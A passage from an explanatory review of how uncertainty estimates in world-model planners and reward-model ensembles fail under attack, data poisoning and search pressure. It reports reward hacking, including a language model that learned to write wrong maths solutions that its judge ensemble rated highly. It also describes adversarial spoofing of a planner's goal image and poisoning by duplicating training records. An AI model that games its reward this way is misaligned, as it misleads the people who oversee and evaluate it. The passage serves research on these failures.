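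They then mixed 600 of these photographs with 900 from classes the networks had never seen, and attacked the unfamiliar ones. As the attack was allowed to make larger changes, the networks eventually became less uncertain about the unfamiliar photographs than about the familiar ones. The ensemble was the least robust under attack, although it was the best method on Ovadia and colleagues' corrupted photographs. Ledda and colleagues think a larger ensemble might resist better.

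A small change to an input can do more damage if the uncertainty measure can vary steeply. If U(g) is the distance from an input to its nearest training example, moving the input by 0.1 changes U(g) by at most 0.1. DUQ instead measures distance between a network's features, which can move much further when an image changes slightly. Even small changes quickly degraded its ranking of unfamiliar images. Distance between the images themselves is harder to attack, but it doesn't reliably detect dangers close to the training data.

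### What adversarial training recovers

The standard defence against attacks on predictions is adversarial training, in which the engineer trains the network on the slightly altered inputs that it handles worst. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, tested whether this also protects uncertainty estimates. They attacked 23 image classifiers that other researchers had trained this way, trying both to raise and to lower the entropy of each one's predictions.

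Six of the CIFAR-10 classifiers were tested on how well entropy distinguished familiar photographs from photographs of new classes. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.84 before the attack. Afterwards it was between 0.64 and 0.68 for five of them and 0.35 for the sixth, which usually gave the unfamiliar photograph the lower uncertainty. Adversarial training therefore tends to prevent the complete reversal seen in undefended networks, but the classifiers still lose about half of their advantage over guessing.

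The price is underconfidence. Suppose there are two classes, the first has a true probability of z, and an attacker can shift the network's probability by up to β. Ledda and colleagues prove that adversarial training then favours a prediction of

z − β(2z − 1).

With z at 90% and β at 25 percentage points, the network predicts 70%, and its entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.88 bits. An attacker therefore has more entropy to remove, but the network is also less sure about ordinary inputs. Before any attack, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 classifiers were underconfident, by 9 to 39 percentage points. In a planner, underconfidence raises U0 for familiar, safe goals, so unsafe goals need higher uncertainty too.

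The proof assumes two classes and an idealised endpoint of training. The experiments examine only the entropy of single networks, so they do not show whether adversarial training would protect ensemble disagreement.

### Bayesian networks, training data and world models

Uncertainty estimates can be manipulated even when they average over many possible weights. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) trained a small Bayesian network on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. The letters normally had higher entropy, but small changes to the images nearly erased the difference. Lowering the entropy of letters was harder than raising that of digits, so false alarms were easier to cause than missed detections in this test.

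An attacker may not need a copy of the exact network. When Arce and colleagues attacked a model that predicts wine quality, attacks designed on a different architecture worked almost as well. Attacks designed with only a third of the training data were weaker but still changed the prediction substantially. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains Bayesian networks on attacked examples as a defence. Its tests include an attack that raises entropy, which is relevant to false alarms but not to dangers the planner misses.

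An attacker can also tamper with the data before training. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) describes attacks that reduce or increase a model's uncertainty by deleting or duplicating training records. In linear regression, for example, duplicating every record roughly halves the variance of the slope, although the copies contain no new information.

An attacker can mislead a planner that uses a world model by changing only its goal. *Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested such an attack on LeWorldModel (LeWM), which plans towards a goal image, in a task where the planner pushes a block into position. The attack changed each pixel of the goal image by at most 4/255, so that the image's latent state resembled that of a different block position. When the attack succeeded, the planner left the block next to this false position.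 Random noise of twice the size was harmless, as expected if random changes cancel out. Because the false position is an ordinary one, a measure that checks only whether a latent state is familiar would be unlikely to flag the altered goal.

*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists uncertainty calibration among the properties of world models that attackers may target. It warns of a "predictive safety illusion", in which a confident but wrong prediction makes an unsafe action look certified. This risk matters most for a system like the Jenga filter, which uses the world model itself as the safety check.

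### The arithmetic of search

A planner can reach the same errors without an attacker. Suppose a threshold catches 99% of unsafe goals, so each unsafe candidate slips under it with probability p = 1%, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of n unsafe candidates slips through is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This probability is 63% for 100 candidates and above 99.99% for 1,000. To keep it below 1% for 1,000 candidates, p would have to be about one in 100,000 or lower.

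Real candidates are rarely independent. A thousand small variations on one plan have similar uncertainties, so they may amount to only a few independent candidates. But a planner that refits its distribution to the best candidates samples more heavily where it found high scores, so if an error produced those scores, the search concentrates on the error.

The planner then chooses among the goals that pass the threshold. Suppose it considers 500 safe and 500 unsafe candidates, and the threshold accepts 95% of the safe ones and 1% of the unsafe ones. That leaves 475 safe candidates and 5 unsafe ones, so a random choice would be unsafe about 1% of the time.

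Now suppose that all the survivors have the same true value and the model's prediction errors are normally distributed with mean zero. The standard deviation is 1 for safe candidates and 3 for unsafe candidates, because the model has less information about the unsafe ones. A planner that picks the candidate with the highest predicted value chooses an unsafe one 57% of the time. With ten times as many candidates of each kind, it does so more than 99% of the time.

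The detection rate is 99% throughout this example. A benchmark shows how the measure performs on an average candidate, but the planner acts on the candidate with the highest predicted value among those that passed the threshold. The example does not assume that the model is optimistic on average. General optimism about unfamiliar states, like the inflated rewards in *Biased Dreams*, would make the planner's choices worse.

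A planner that maximises V(g) − λU(g) puts extra pressure on the uncertainty estimate because it searches for goals with low U(g) as well as high V(g), which is partly what an attacker does. If the planner uses a threshold instead, it gains nothing from lowering U(g) further once a goal has passed.

### More planning, worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, directly measured the effect of search on three published world models, including LeWM and DINO-WM. In most tests, the planner used the usual search of 30 rounds with 300 candidates each. After every round, the researchers carried out the current plan in the simulator.

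In one task for DINO-WM, an agent has to go through a door into another room. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39% after the usual 30 and 28% after 60. Throughout the search, the world model predicted that the plan was getting closer to the goal. After 30 rounds, the planner no longer solved 52% of the problems it had solved earlier in the search.

Part of the problem came from the data. The agent's recorded positions moved half as far as the agent did in the images, so the model underestimated the effect of each action, and the search exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. After Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the success rate rose to 82% and the planner lost only 5% of the problems it had solved. The faulty model had a normal validation loss, so ordinary testing did not reveal the error.

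They also checked whether any score could distinguish failed plans from successful ones. On this task and one where a robot arm moves a cube, every score had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.63. Distance to the nearest training example did no better than guessing, because nearly all the failed plans ended in imagined states that were as close to the training data as real images are. The planner had chosen those plans because their imagined end states looked like the goal.

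Longer search doesn't always do this. Of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and six lost at most 8%. These were failures to reach a goal, not breaches of a safety constraint, so they show that search can find a model's errors but not how often those errors would be dangerous.

### Uncertainty penalties when a policy exploits the model

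An earlier study asked whether uncertainty still tracks error once a policy has learned to exploit a model. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained ensembles to predict the movements of two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. They first tested the ensembles on data from other policies. They then trained policies inside the models with no uncertainty penalty, selected those whose imagined returns were much higher than their real ones, and replayed the imagined steps in the simulator. The table gives the rank correlation between each uncertainty measure and the true prediction error:

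| | HalfCheetah, other policies | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between members | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest noise level any member predicts | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

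Exploitation weakened the better measures considerably on HalfCheetah but hardly at all on Hopper. However, these policies were trained without an uncertainty penalty, so their training did not favor low uncertainty. The correlations might be lower for a policy that had learned to exploit the model while keeping uncertainty low.

The measures were better at detecting errors than at detecting unfamiliarity. The ensemble's standard deviation had an AUROC of 0.90 for identifying the 10% of steps with the largest prediction errors, and 0.79 for identifying the 10% farthest from the training data. Lu and colleagues note that a penalty can be low far from the data, and suggest that this may help because the model is sometimes accurate there. But a planner that avoids dangers by avoiding unfamiliar steps can't rely on such a measure to detect them.

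Results from 2026 are less encouraging for models that plan in latent states. Khan and Šiljak's ensemble ranked errors at close to chance over long rollouts. Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among five DINO-WM predictors, which raised success on the door task from 39% to 61%, but the planner still failed on more than a third of the problems.

### Failure with a perfect model

An uncertainty penalty can also hide a different problem. Many methods train a value function on imagined rollouts that start from recorded states and last only a few steps, to stop errors from building up. The value function learns by the update

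Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would take there. Some states can be reached only on the last step of a rollout, whatever the agent does. The update uses their values as targets but never corrects them. If the value of such a state is 50 too high and γ is 0.99, the value of a state ten steps earlier can end up about 45 too high. The policy then heads for these states because their values look good.

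Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, exposed the problem by replacing the learned model with the true simulator. MOBILE, a leading method with an uncertainty penalty, should have improved. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, the scores with data of mixed medium and expert quality were:

| | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, perfect model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, perfect model |
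|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 108 | 85 | 102 | 109 |
| Hopper | 113 | 6 | 110 | 107 |
| Walker2d | 115 | 8 | 116 | 104 |

A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty was zero and did nothing to lower the uncorrected values. Zero uncertainty satisfies *MOPO*'s error-bound condition here, but that theorem covers complete rollouts, and the algorithms train on truncated ones. Sims and colleagues conclude that penalties had been helping largely by accident, because they tend to be high far from the data, where the edge-of-reach states usually lie. In a simple test environment, correcting the values of just 0.4% of states was enough to fix the training.

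RAVL, the alternative from Sims and colleagues, trains several value functions and uses the lowest value any of them gives. The value functions disagree about edge-of-reach states because training doesn't correct any of them there, so their disagreement remains a useful measure of uncertainty even when the model is perfect. RAVL doesn't deal with errors in the model itself, but Sims and colleagues say the benchmark models were accurate enough that this didn't matter much.

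The edge-of-reach problem affects only planners and agents that learn values from truncated rollouts. DINO-WM and LeWM's planners avoid it by comparing the last imagined state directly with the goal, although the search can exploit this comparison instead. Truncation is still used, as in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, so better world models alone won't eliminate the problem.

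### Reward-model ensembles

Language-model training involves a similar search. A reward model learns from people's choices between answers and scores new ones. Developers train a language model to earn high scores, or they use best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises because of the reward model's errors while the answers get no better or get worse.

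*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested two cautious ways to combine the scores of several reward models. One takes the lowest score, and the other subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average, much like V(g) − λU(g). A separate "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. With best-of-n sampling, neither rule led to over-optimisation, whereas the plain average did when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, both rules reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model.

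*Helping or Herding?* (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion using preferences from human annotators. It examined several real reward hacks that ensembles didn't prevent. Suppose member i gives an answer the score

true quality + b + eᵢ,

where b is an error that all the members share and eᵢ is the member's own error. Averaging n members divides the standard deviation of the independent errors by √n but leaves b unchanged. The disagreement depends only on the eᵢ, so a penalty on it can't detect b either. As the search continues, it favours answers with a large b.

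Later work has reduced the computing resources ensembles need without removing this limit. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one network with three output layers performed about as well as three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes another way to save resources, by training small sets of add-on weights, but warns that any single reward model can still inherit systematic biases. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the n members of an ensemble are unbiased, the loss from their independent errors shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many members. If they share a bias, a larger ensemble only makes the language model converge on the biased target.

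*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports this kind of failure in training. A language model learned to solve mathematics problems, with an ensemble of other models judging its solutions. Accuracy improved at first, but with further training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising, as had happened with a single judge. The model had apparently learned to write solutions that all the judges rated highly, even when they were wrong.

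### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to search less. Considering 10 unsafe candidates instead of 1,000 lowers the probability that at least one goes undetected from above 99.99% to 9.6%. But the planner also finds fewer good plans. If the true values of candidates follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 10 is only 1.5 above it. Tian and colleagues used separate problems to choose when to stop searching, which raised success on the door task from 39% to 56%. The best stopping point differs between tasks, and finding it requires carrying out plans and observing the results.

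Keeping a planner near its training data rules out unfamiliar plans that would have worked. When Tian and colleagues limited every action to the range in the training data, success on the door task rose to 52%, but it fell from 64% to 61% on the cube task and from 77% to 70% on a two-room task. The limit also missed failures in which every action was ordinary and only the sequence was unusual. A stricter limit on whole sequences would catch more of these failures, but it would exclude more of the accurate predictions that Lu and colleagues found far from the data.

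For a planner, the equivalent of adversarial training is to carry out the plans that its search favours, record the real results and retrain the model on them. This addresses the cause directly. In a simulator, it takes only computing time, but on the Jenga robot it would mean toppling the tower repeatedly. Each retrained model may also have new errors, so the engineer has to repeat the search.

Taking the worst case over a set of models lowers performance somewhat even when the goals are safe. If the models' errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of five predictions is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 50 is 2.25 below. The planner can therefore choose a mediocre but familiar goal over a valuable but unfamiliar one. RAVL scored 91 on one Hopper dataset, compared with 107 for MOBILE, but it matched or beat MOBILE on several others.

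Tian and colleagues propose checking each plan against its own prediction. The world models they studied predict one state for every five actions, and many different sets of five actions lead to the same state. A small network therefore takes two successive predicted states and estimates only the sum of the actions between them, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match the estimate. This raised success from 39% to 76% on the door task and from 64% to 79% on the cube task, and added at most 3.1% to the planning time.

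The check brought no significant gain for planners that had rarely lost a solved problem, and for one of them success fell from 67% to 52%. Even on the door task, the planner lost 10% of the problems it had solved. The check becomes part of the score the planner optimises, so with a longer search the planner may find plans that pass the check but still fail. With 60 rounds of search instead of 30, success on the door task was 65%.
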